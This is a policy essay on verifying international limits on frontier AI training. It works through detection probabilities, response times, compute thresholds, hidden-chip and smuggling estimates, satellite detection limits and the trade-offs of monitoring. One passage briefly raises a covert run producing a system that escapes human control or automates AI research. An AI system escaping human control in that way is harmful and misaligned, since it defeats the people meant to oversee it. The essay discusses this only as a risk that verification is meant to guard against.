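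The deadline depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three months if the material is inside used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. In the 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary, the agency set matching goals for detection: one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium outside used fuel, three months for the same material inside it, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The one-month goal applied to Iran's stock, but the agency could not check it for a year.

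The 2001 glossary also gave the detection probabilities that the agency used to plan how much material to measure. They were 90% where it wanted a high chance of noticing that a significant quantity was missing, and 20% where it accepted a low chance. It usually held the chance of a false alarm to 5% or less, because inspectors have to investigate each alarm. The 2022 edition keeps the significant quantities but describes detection targets that the agency sets for each state.

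These numbers look more scientific than they are. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), Cochran accepted the estimate of seven to ten days, noting that Los Alamos had made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. A one-month goal therefore allows a state to finish its bomb parts before anyone notices. Seven to ten days is also too short for diplomacy, and Cochran doubted it was even enough time for a report to get from the agency's staff to the UN Security Council. He had argued earlier, with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were about eight times too large.

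Nitze and the IAEA both gave up on ruling out all cheating and settled for ruling out cheating that would benefit the violator. Inspectors can meet this standard, but someone has to work out which violations would bring a benefit and how soon.

### How much time a covert project leaves

A covert AI project succeeds when it has a model with the capability that the agreement was meant to prevent or give warning of. The other side needs time to respond, so the time available for detection is the project's duration minus the response time.

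Suppose that monitors have a 10% chance of discovering a covert project in each month after it begins. Their chance of missing it for 24 months in a row is 0.9^24, or 8%, so they find 92% of such projects within two years. But if the project needs only six months to finish its model, and the other government needs three months to confirm the evidence, choose a response and carry it out, then monitors must discover the project in its first three months. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9^3, or 27%. They find another 20% of projects in the next three months, too late for a response to take effect before the model is finished.

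In general, if the monthly chance of detection is *h*, the project takes *T* months and the response takes *R*, the chance of finding the project in time is

1 − (1 − *h*)^(*T* − *R*),

and it is zero if the response takes as long as the project. The table keeps the monthly chance at 10%.

| Length of the project | Response takes 1 month | Response takes 3 months | Response takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
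| 6 months | 41% | 27% | 0% |
| 12 months | 69% | 61% | 47% |
| 18 months | 83% | 79% | 72% |

For a six-month project, doubling the monthly chance of detection to 20% would raise the share of such projects found in time from 27% to 49%. Cutting the response time from three months to one would instead raise it to 41%, without new sensors. To find 90% in time with a three-month response, monitors would need a monthly detection chance of about 54%.

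The chance of finding a violation in time also depends on how much preparation the cheat needs. If the cheat must first spend a year building a data center and acquiring chips, and monitors have the same 10% chance of finding the project each month during construction, the six-month project becomes an 18-month one and monitors find 79% of such projects in time. A state that already has hidden chips and a suitable building can skip that year.

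The monthly chance of detection will vary between projects, because a cheat can run more slowly to be harder to find. With 100,000 H100s, a cheat could finish a run of 10^26 operations in a month, before a three-month response could stop it, but a site that big is hard to hide. With 5,000, the run would take 19 months, and monitors with a 10% monthly chance of detection would have an 82% chance of finding it in time to stop it. However, a smaller site would probably lower the monthly chance too.

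### After the model exists

Nuclear inspectors concentrate on an early stage of bomb-making for a similar reason, treating the production of plutonium or enriched uranium as the warning sign. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that a state can assemble a weapon in small laboratories that outsiders are unlikely to notice, but producing the material usually takes large plants or gives off detectable emissions.

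Training is the conspicuous stage of AI development. It produces a file of weights, and a trillion weights stored at one byte each would fit on an ordinary hard drive. The United States found out about the SS-23 missiles late, but the governments that held them could still destroy them, and most promised to. A state that had trained a forbidden model, however, could delete it in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. The inspectors would again have to search a whole country for something small.

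Detection at this point comes too late, because the other side can't take the model away. But it does learn that its rival has cheated, and perhaps what the model can do, so it can prepare defenses, resume its own development or impose penalties. It may even limit the damage by finding the chips, since the violator needs a lot of them to run many copies of a large model.

Monitoring during training would reveal violations sooner, at least on declared chips. Suppose an operator secretly switched 100,000 declared H100s from serving users to training. An annual audit might uncover the run eleven months after it ended, and even a monthly audit might come just too late. Continuous measurements of power use and network traffic could reveal the change within days, before the run had produced a model worth much.

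The response can be faster too. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a regime in which every AI chip sits in a monitored facility, inspectors have continuing physical access, and someone can cut the power to the whole building from one point. If inspectors have the authority to do this, *R* falls from months to perhaps hours. A fast response is far harder at an undeclared site, where it may take months to establish what the building is.

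Some proposals call for action before any forbidden run begins. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, wants the two governments to agree on early indicators, such as unusual growth in computing power or in the share of AI research that AI systems do on their own, and to slow specified work when those indicators appear. This would make *T* longer but cause more false alarms, because a company may buy many chips just to serve more customers.

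### Why the size that matters keeps shrinking

A compute threshold becomes outdated much faster than a plutonium threshold because algorithms keep improving, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 2036 as it is now. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this improvement as a compute efficiency gain. If a new training method brings a threefold gain, a developer can reach a given capability with a third of the computation, or use the original amount to train a more capable model.

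Researchers disagree about how fast this is happening. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that estimated the gain at roughly two to six times a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single capability scale. Their estimates were higher than earlier ones, though broadly consistent with them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracked the least computation any model had needed to reach each of several capability levels. Its headline figure, which means the requirement halves every two months, depends on the researcher's subjective weighting of the levels. The median across levels was lower, at 16 times a year.

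The MIRI measure is closest to the problem of a covert project, since a cheat may only want to reproduce what someone else has already done. Suppose a run of 10^26 operations produces a dangerous model today, and a cheat wants to train an equally capable one in six months. The cheat would need about 16,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed. The table shows how many it would need later if these rates continued.

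| Yearly gain in efficiency | H100s needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5,300 | 1,800 |
| 6 times | 2,600 | 440 |
| 16 times | 990 | 60 |
| 60 times | 260 | 4 |

The last row should not be taken literally, because it extends a very high estimate for two years, and a model that matches another on benchmarks may still be worse at the work that matters. But even at three times a year, the number of chips needed falls by almost nine-tenths in two years. The same facility can also finish the job sooner, which leaves less time to detect it.

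Developers also add capability after the main training run through further training, usually on a much smaller scale. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafted at MIRI with this in mind, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Koopmanschap and Barten list a separate ceiling of 10^23 for training added to an existing model. A cheat who began with a capable model could perform 10^23 operations on 100 H100s in 29 days. The extra computation a model does when answering a question would not count as training.

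It is also unclear where to set a threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten compared four proposals to prohibit training runs above a fixed size, with ceilings ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, so they chose a low ceiling. They would also ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, which leaves a comfortable margin for now, but a sixtyfold gain in efficiency would cut that time to one month.

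Parties could lower the threshold as methods improve. Koopmanschap and Barten find that this would make hidden sites much harder to detect, because the relevant sites become smaller and look more like ordinary buildings. They expect this to be the first of the inspectors' jobs to become impossible. Monitoring a known chip is about as hard whether the ceiling is 10^26 or 10^24, and the few factories that make advanced chips remain easy to watch.

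The other option is to slow the improvement. Scher and colleagues would prohibit some research into AI algorithms, with interviews and whistleblower protection to help enforce the ban. This might keep a threshold useful for longer. But inspectors would also have to verify that no one is doing the banned research, which is much harder to see than a data center because a researcher can have an idea about training methods anywhere.

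### After detection, what?

The examples so far assume that the other side responds. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the response was the neglected half of the problem. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), written for the research organization RAND, he considered why the risk of detection may not deter a violator who expects to benefit even if caught. He raised the question for a wider audience in "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961.

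*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) sets out the argument that a state planning to cheat will study how to escape the penalty as well as how to avoid discovery. It may hope to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". People around the world soon forget a violation, and the injured government may have other business with the violator that it doesn't want to endanger. Iklé distinguished military responses that merely restore the situation that existed before the agreement from those that leave the violator worse off. If the injured side will only restore the old situation, the violator gains if it gets away with cheating and loses nothing if caught.

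A little arithmetic shows why he wanted more than restoration. Say a successful covert project is worth *G* to the cheat, and a project found in time is worth nothing and brings a penalty *L*. If the chance of timely detection is *q*, cheating pays on average when

(1 − *q*)*G* > *qL*.

If the chance of detection, *q*, is 27%, the penalty, *L*, has to be about 2.7 times the prize to deter a violation. If the response to a detected violation only restores the old situation, *L* is zero, and any chance of detection below 100% is too low to deter.

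Late detection can still help deter cheating, even though it gives no warning. If the other side would impose the same penalty whenever it discovered the project, the 92% chance of discovery within two years counts too, and a penalty of about 0.8 times the prize would be enough. But by then the cheating state would have the model and be more powerful, so other governments may be less willing to punish it, and it may be better able to withstand the penalty.

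For AI, Iklé's restorative response would be to resume the training that the agreement had stopped. But the injured side would be starting late, and it would first have to reassemble its chips and staff. It could shorten the delay by keeping them ready for a training run, though its rival might reasonably see that as preparation for cheating. Agreeing on consequences in advance, as Daley suggests, would save some of the time that governments otherwise spend arguing.

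In a paper for the arms-control project Deep Cuts, Edward Ifft called the response to violations probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran. Roberts was somewhat more hopeful, because by 2001 governments had set up permanent bodies to handle compliance disputes and had learned more about using sanctions. But he noted that states seldom join in punishing a violation that does not threaten them, and that many American allies had come to doubt US evidence of cheating. *R* includes the time spent persuading allies.

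Proposals for limiting AI development still leave much of this open. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis does not cover what happens after a violation is detected. Scher and colleagues propose sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort, action to disrupt the forbidden project. The threat of disruption may deter better than a trade penalty, but a government would want very good evidence before carrying it out, and collecting that evidence takes time.

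### Could one small violation be decisive?

Nitze's test depends on some violations being too small to matter. The harm from 72 hidden missiles, for example, is limited to what 72 missiles can do. A critic can object that AI does not work this way, because a single undetected run might produce a system that gives its owner a lasting advantage or escapes human control. Scher and colleagues worry in particular about AI that can take over AI research, since each generation might then build a better one within months. If that happened inside a covert project, the project's initial size would be a poor guide to how much harm it could do, and even a small residual uncertainty would be hard to accept.

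The standard reply is that a covert project short of computing power falls behind because it can train only smaller models, run fewer experiments and operate fewer copies of its models. If it has a tenth of the leader's computing power and uses equally good methods, it needs about two years of progress to match what the leader can do today, assuming efficiency improves threefold a year. If efficiency improves sixtyfold a year, it needs about seven months. The leader would also advance during that time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If the leader's computing power grew at that rate, a project that stayed the same size would go from a tenth of it to 1/250 in two years.

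Some evidence suggests that small projects also benefit less from better methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains depend heavily on scale. At 10^16 operations, a decade of new methods might have yielded only a 20-fold improvement, compared with an earlier general estimate of 22,000-fold. But a covert project worth worrying about would probably use at least a hundred million times as much computation, so it could expect a much larger improvement.

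The reply is much stronger for Daley's warning agreement than for a cap, because the declared projects keep growing under his agreement and a small hidden project would have to catch up with them. If a cap holds the declared projects at a ceiling, the hidden project only has to exceed that ceiling. With a ceiling of 10^24 operations, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach the limit in 29 days and could perform ten times as much computation in less than ten months. It would then be ahead of every compliant party, although a cluster of that size would be too small to matter in a race.

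Some dangers also depend on what a model can do rather than on who is ahead. A system that could help someone design a pathogen would be just as dangerous if a rival had a better one. Governments that mainly fear losing a race can therefore tolerate more hidden computing power than those that fear a catastrophe from any sufficiently capable system. For the second group, a violation involving only a few hundred chips might already be consequential.

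## How much computing power could stay hidden

Researchers have tried to estimate how many chips could stay hidden. Some subtract the chips they can trace from the total produced, some work out how small a data center must be for satellites to miss it, and others model how many chips a state could divert before an agreement began.

### Subtracting the known chips from the total

Koopmanschap and Barten took the first approach, using ownership data from the research group Epoch AI. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, the group had traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and the remaining 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expected that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

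The figure of one million is therefore a judgment rather than a count, and it is sensitive to errors in the estimated total. If factories had made 5% more chips than estimated, there would be another million that nobody was looking for. UN inspectors had the same difficulty in Iraq, where a small error in the army's records could look like a stockpile.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million chips as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. The true maximum is probably much lower, because these chips are likely to have many owners in many countries. But the ceiling would be too low if a state hid chips whose owner is known, since knowing who bought 200,000 chips doesn't establish where they are. Under an agreement, inspectors could at least ask the owner to show them the chips.

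Smuggling shows how supply records fail when someone tries to evade them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the time, and a third of China's.

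The researchers estimated this number in two ways. On the export side, they added up the chips that indictments and press investigations described as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up for undiscovered smuggling. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of gray-market sellers by the amount each might sell. The first method gave a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000. The similarity is encouraging, although both intervals were so wide that they would probably have overlapped even if the medians had been further apart.

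Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of smuggling is detected. The researchers used a median of 25% and a range from 10% to 80%, drawing partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 of the reported H100-equivalents reached China, the total smuggled would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 1.5 million at 10%.

Many smuggled chips may be in ordinary data centers that China could readily declare under an agreement. But if China omitted them, American inspectors who compared its declaration with export records would not notice the omission. Comparing a company's purchases with a count of the chips at its sites can reveal that some are missing. A Singaporean cloud company had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The comparison did not show where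 the other 50,000 or so were.

### The 10-megawatt limit

Without records, inspectors have to look for the data centers themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts if nobody has tried to hide them. Ten megawatts is enough to power roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Smaller data centers are much harder to detect.

Smaller data centers are harder to detect, mainly because their cooling is less distinctive. Their electricity use is also easier to confuse with that of other customers.

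| Computing power | Electricity | Cooling visible from outside | Data centers at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, unusual for a building of this size | 335 to 1,325 worldwide |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, also common on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between the counts for 10 MW and 0.1 MW |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units, of a kind found on 43% of US commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 worldwide |

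The counts come from a 2023 study that probably missed some company-owned and Chinese sites. They also leave out other buildings that, like data centers, draw nearly the same power day and night, such as cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated warehouses and some factories. At 0.1 megawatts, a data center is one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers. Inspectors would need the local utility's help to examine its records and permission to fly an aircraft over the site for a closer look, neither of which they need for satellite images.

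The 10-megawatt figure is based on a single study, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer tested software that recognizes data centers in images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The study therefore did not test whether the software can find sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Four sites is also a very small sample, since software that recognized half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the study does not establish the smallest detectable size, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

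Recognizing a data center in a picture is easier than finding one in a whole country. If a country has two million commercial buildings and software wrongly flags one in every thousand as a data center, analysts will have to investigate 2,000 false alarms.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is more cautious about what public images can do. It focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts and finds satellite images useful for following their construction, but "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch". Both of its case studies began with a known site. At Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, a developer announced in April 2025 that a data center's steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. In Memphis, aerial photographs revealed 35 gas turbines at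 xAI's Colossus data center, which had permits for 15. Inspectors could check declared sites this way.

Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state actively concealing a data center could hide 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think the larger size would be difficult to conceal, and describe the whole range as very uncertain. A site with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a month, while one with 10,000 would need most of a year.

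### What a public map leaves out

Epoch AI also maps individual data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten reported that its map covered sites holding 15% of the world's AI chips. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's *Methodology* put the map's coverage at 46% of global AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

Epoch has been expanding its map beyond the United States and now includes smaller sites abroad than in the United States. The two percentages may also measure slightly different things, because Koopmanschap and Barten give a share of chips rather than of computing capacity. A map that concentrates on large, recent data centers will tend to cover a larger share of capacity than of chips, since newer chips are more powerful.

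Epoch AI leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024 and gives priority to large ones, so the missing 54% should not be read as hidden. It acknowledges that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power. Governments with access to company records should be able to find much more. The wide interval is more worrying, because Epoch AI cannot say whether its map covers a third of the world's capacity or three-quarters.

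Even after a site is found, some doubt remains about what is inside. Epoch usually estimates a data center's power from the number and type of cooling units around it, then infers how many chips that power could run. Its analysis suggests that these power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. But its researchers once mistook the equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for the building's size. Standard Amazon data centers have no obvious external fans, yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space, but for now, not every site above 10 megawatts has conspicuous cooling.

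### How much a state could set aside before an agreement

*AI 2040*, a policy scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, estimates how much computing power China could set aside without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The project's forecasters want the two countries to slow the development of superintelligence together, and in their scenario the countries agree to do so in 2029. The estimate assumes that China deliberately cheats, diverting chips from a year before the agreement begins, and that the United States carries out the recommended controls competently.

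In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power at the start of 2029. The median estimate is that China could divert about 1.5 million of these, or roughly 0.75%, at the beginning, before anyone has had time to search for them. The 80% interval runs from 0.1% to 1.4% of the world total.

One branch of the scenario follows a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The authors think monitors would very likely discover a project of that size, but they are less sure of this than of their other safeguards. In the scenario, governments are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, partly because they have much better lie detectors. An agreement signed before those tools existed would have to rely on today's methods.

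Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed some text to the scenario, gives a simpler version of the estimate in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He reports that the project expects governments to locate 98.5% of existing chips. They would find the largest data centers easily and trace most other chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. He adds that a state using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

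If the hidden share is probably between 0.1% and 1.4%, then 1.5% is a pessimistic estimate. It is a share of the world's chips, but Alexander then describes the United States as confident that it knows where at least 98.5% of *China's* chips are. By Epoch's figures, China had roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If China's share were still a tenth in 2029, hiding 1.5% of the world's total would mean hiding 15% of its own.

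Public researchers have identified the owners of only 78% of chips, so the AI Futures estimate depends heavily on governments having better records. That assumption is reasonable for legally sold chips but less so for smuggled ones, which may already have made up 3% of the world's stock in 2025. To keep the hidden share below 1.5%, governments would need either tighter controls than the recent ones or a way to locate many of the smuggled chips.

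The claim about a decade depends on how much a shortage of chips slows AI research. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) gives a best guess that, with a tenth of the computing power, the rapid acceleration it expects from AI-driven research would take six times as long (80% interval: 3.5 to 8 times). If each further tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with a hundredth of the leaders' computing power would take 36 times as long, with a range of 12 to 64. Even at the low end of that range, the covert project would need more than a decade to do what the leaders do in a year.

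This extrapolates far from an uncertain guess. A covert project could also go faster by copying published research, and *AI 2040* would make all AI research public. Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, writes that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Most of their doubt about the slowdown comes from not knowing how quickly AI software is improving.

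### Why the estimates are closer than they look

A researcher at MIRI has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, but writes that nobody knows. The guess allows for chips that a state hid beforehand and for ordinary gaming chips pooled for AI work.

As shares of the world's chip stock, Koopmanschap and Barten's range and the AI Futures range overlap. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate is much lower in absolute terms, but the stock is about ten times larger in the 2029 scenario than in the data they used. The table counts each chip in their data as one H100-equivalent and measures MIRI's guess against the same total.

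| Estimate | Computing power (H100-equivalents) | Share of the world's stock | Time to perform 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten, chips unaccounted for | About 1 million | 5% | 3 days |
| Epoch AI, smuggled into China through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 1% to 7% | 10 to 2 days |
| MIRI researcher, missed by an agreement | 10,000 to 500,000 | 0.05% to 2.5% | 9.5 months to 6 days |
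| AI Futures Project, diverted by 2029 | 200,000 to 2.8 million | 0.1% to 1.4% | 2 weeks to 1 day |

The last column assumes that one developer controls all the chips and can link them, which is unlikely for chips scattered among smugglers or unknown owners. The first two rows both rely on Epoch's work, so they don't independently confirm each other.

If the hidden share of the world's computing power stays about the same, the hidden amount will grow with the total. Governments that waited for the total to grow tenfold could face ten times as much hidden computing power when an agreement began. The MIRI researcher expects the hidden amount to shrink after that, as chips wear out and monitors find more of them, but knows of no good estimate of how long chips last.

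All of these amounts are large compared with the thresholds in some proposals. Even 10,000 H100s could exceed a ceiling of 10^24 operations in about three days. Knowing that 98.5% of chips are under control is therefore little reassurance to a government that wants a cap that low, though it is more reassuring under a warning agreement.

### How different sources work together

Suppose that monitors are looking for a hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents. Satellites have a 60% chance of finding it, power records 50%, supply records 40% and whistleblowers 30%. If the methods fail independently, the chance that all four miss the site is

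0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.084,

so monitors have about a 92% chance of finding it, although no single method is better than 60%.

For a site of 1,000 H100-equivalents, these chances might be 10%, 10%, 20% and 15%, which makes the chance of finding it by at least one method only 45%. All these numbers are invented, but they illustrate why adding methods helps less at small sites. A smaller data center gives off less heat, uses less electricity, requires fewer purchases and employs fewer people, so each method is less likely to detect it.

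The number of employees matters especially for whistleblowing. If each person who knows about a project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 300 people has a 95% chance of exposure within the year. With 50 people the chance is 39%, and with ten it is about 10%. These figures assume that people decide independently, but in practice a government that frightens one employee into silence will probably frighten the rest.

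Analysts can also use one source to decide where to look with another. Epoch AI first learned of new Amazon data centers in Mississippi from a newspaper report. Once the researchers knew the county, they searched satellite images of it, found freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana. The site would have been lost among images of the whole country, but knowing the county made it possible to identify. Whistleblowers and purchase records could make satellites far more useful by narrowing the search in the same way.

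Using several sources also gives a better estimate of what a known site contains. Epoch had six estimates of the power capacity of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, drawn from direct reports and from its own models of cooling and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147. If Abilene's owner had declared 80 megawatts per building, inspectors would have had good reason to question the figure, though they could not have told 147 from 155.

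### Stating the doubt as a number

A statement of residual uncertainty should give the size of the violation, the probability that it occurs and goes undetected, and the time allowed for finding it. A government told only that it could find 98.5% of chips would not know how likely it is to miss something that matters.

The AI Futures estimate of how much computing power China could divert has a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents and an 80% interval from 200,000 to 2.8 million. If the remaining 20% is split evenly between the two ends, China would have a 90% chance of being able to divert more than 200,000 and a 10% chance of being able to divert more than 2.8 million. These probabilities assume that China tries to divert computing power and diverts as much as it can.

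A government would have to add its own estimates of whether China would try to hide chips and how quickly monitors would find them. The illustrative figures below assume a 30% chance that China tries and a 5% chance of discovery in each month after the agreement begins. They give the probability that China has hidden more than a given amount of computing power and that monitors have still not found it.

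| Hidden computing power | When the agreement begins | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 200,000 H100-equivalents | 27% | 15% | 8% |
| More than 1.5 million | 15% | 8% | 4% |
| More than 2.8 million | 3% | 1.6% | 0.9% |

By the estimate in the middle row, there is about a 4% chance that China will hide more than 1.5 million H100-equivalents and keep them hidden for two years. Someone who thinks China is certain to try would raise that to about 15%, and someone who thinks a project that large would be easy to find would lower it. They could then argue about how likely China is to try and how easy the project would be to find, instead of whether the agreement is "verifiable".

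The table oversimplifies by giving every project the same chance of discovery. Larger projects should be easier to find, which would lower the bottom row in later years. The table also covers only China, but a Chinese government would want the same calculation for the United States.

### Why research is harder to check than chips

Some agreements would also restrict research into better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) draws on a study of the innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The study found that about half of the innovations took less computing power to develop than 8 H100s provide. Clusters that small are less than a thousandth of the 10-megawatt limit, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find them all.

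Engineers report that many ideas that look promising in small experiments stop working well in larger models, so a covert laboratory would need more chips to find out which ones were worth keeping. Monitors who missed the discovery might therefore still catch the large-scale test. Scher also suggests reviewing the code for training runs on monitored chips to prevent a state from using its secret discoveries on its biggest clusters, though the state could still use them on any cluster it had hidden.

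A research ban also needs a definition of forbidden research, which Scher leaves open. Inspectors don't need such a definition to count chips. The same software improvement might make a model cheaper both to run for customers and to train, so a company could honestly describe its work as reducing running costs while also reducing training costs. If the rule were vague, inspectors couldn't determine whether the company had broken it, even with complete access to its files.

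Researchers are easier to watch than their ideas. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance the most capable AI systems. Of the 28 ways Scher lists to check or support a research ban, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering seem the most promising against covert projects. Governments could reward informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also speculatively estimates that criminal penalties would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, since most people and companies obey the law.

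This approach becomes weaker as AI systems do more of the research. A laboratory that replaced most of its staff with AI would have fewer people who could report it or talk to inspectors. Once AI can do the work alone, a covert project needs only a capable model and enough chips to run it. Scher therefore considers secret data centers the hardest problem for a research ban, as they are for limits on chips.

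*AI 2040* proposes publishing AI research instead of banning most of it. Publication would let other governments see more of what companies were doing and reduce the reward for keeping discoveries secret. It would also let a covert project use every published improvement. A successful ban would deny the project those improvements, but inspectors would have much more trouble telling whether the ban was working.

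Verifying compliance with a ban could also involve installing monitoring software on researchers' computers, interviewing officials, and searching private property. Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

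## Why closer monitoring can make an agreement harder to accept

Governments also resist monitoring because a rival can use what it learns for other purposes. An inspector who counts the chips in a data center may also learn where its electricity comes from, which of its customers are military, and how a leading laboratory organizes its training runs. More thorough inspections make cheating harder, but they also reveal more of this information.

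Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this conflict the transparency-security trade-off. They use it to explain why states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though both sides would save money. They consider fear of cheating, the usual explanation, incomplete because a state could calm its rival's fear by letting in enough inspectors. They built a mathematical model to show why a state might refuse to do so.

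### A minimum that deters and a maximum that is safe

The model has two states, one that could build up its arms and an inspecting state that wants to prevent this. In each period, the inspecting state proposes how to divide what the two are disputing. The other state accepts or rejects the proposal, decides whether to admit monitors, and may secretly invest in arms. An investment costs *k* and succeeds within the period with probability *λ*. If it fails, monitors notice the attempt with probability *τ*.

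An agreement saves the two states the cost of arming or fighting. This saving, *S*, is the most the inspecting state can offer as a reward for compliance, because if it gave away more it would be better off with no agreement. A state that cheats loses the reward if monitors catch it. It also loses the reward if it succeeds in arming, because the model assumes that a newly armed state reveals its weapons at once to demand more. The chance that a cheating state loses the reward in a given period is *λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*).

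Let *G* be the difference between what the state would have with the new weapons and what it would have after being caught. The state complies if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*,

where *δ*, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes benefits in the next period worth slightly less than benefits now. In words, the reward that the state can expect to lose by cheating must be at least as large as its expected gain from the weapons, minus the cost of trying to get them.

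Suppose *δ* is 0.95 and the disputed issues are worth 1 in each period, so their total discounted value is 20. Let *S* be 2, *G* 10 and *k* 0.1. If a secret investment has a 5% chance of success in each period, the right side of the inequality is 0.95 × 0.05 × 10 − 0.1, or 0.375. The left side reaches that amount when *τ* is about 16%. The table gives the detection probability needed to deter cheating as the chance of success rises and everything else stays the same.

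| Chance that cheating succeeds in a period | Average time to succeed | Detection probability needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 periods | 16% |
| 10% | 10 periods | 39% |
| 15% | 6.7 periods | 64% |
| 20% | 5 periods | 93% |

If a period is a month, rather poor monitoring can deter a covert project that takes 20 months on average, while deterring one that takes five months requires monitors who almost never miss it. If the chance of success in each period is above 21%, even certain detection does not deter cheating, because the cheating state so often finishes before the other can act. Coe and Vaynman exclude that case by assuming that each period is too short for a state to make much progress. The table shows the direction of the effect better than its size, because in the full model a higher chance of success also changes what both states could expect without an agreement.

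There is a maximum acceptable level of monitoring as well as a minimum, because monitoring can improve the inspecting state's prospects in a conflict. That state may learn which sites to attack first, or how weak its rival's forces are. Beyond some level of access, it would gain more by using that knowledge to attack or to build up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. The inspected state foresees this and refuses to allow that much access.

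An agreement is possible only if the minimum chance of detection required is no higher than the maximum the inspected state can safely allow. If that maximum were 50%, an agreement would be possible in the top two rows of the table but not in the bottom two, even if the inspected state were willing to comply in all four.

The trade-off disappears when states can deter cheating with national technical means, which are their own satellites, sensors and intelligence. States would use these anyway, so an agreement that relies on them exposes nothing new. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can each arm and inspect, and find that no agreement is possible if the trade-off is too severe for either. China or the United States, whichever had more to lose from inspections, could therefore block an agreement that suited the other.

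### Why monitoring never has to be perfect

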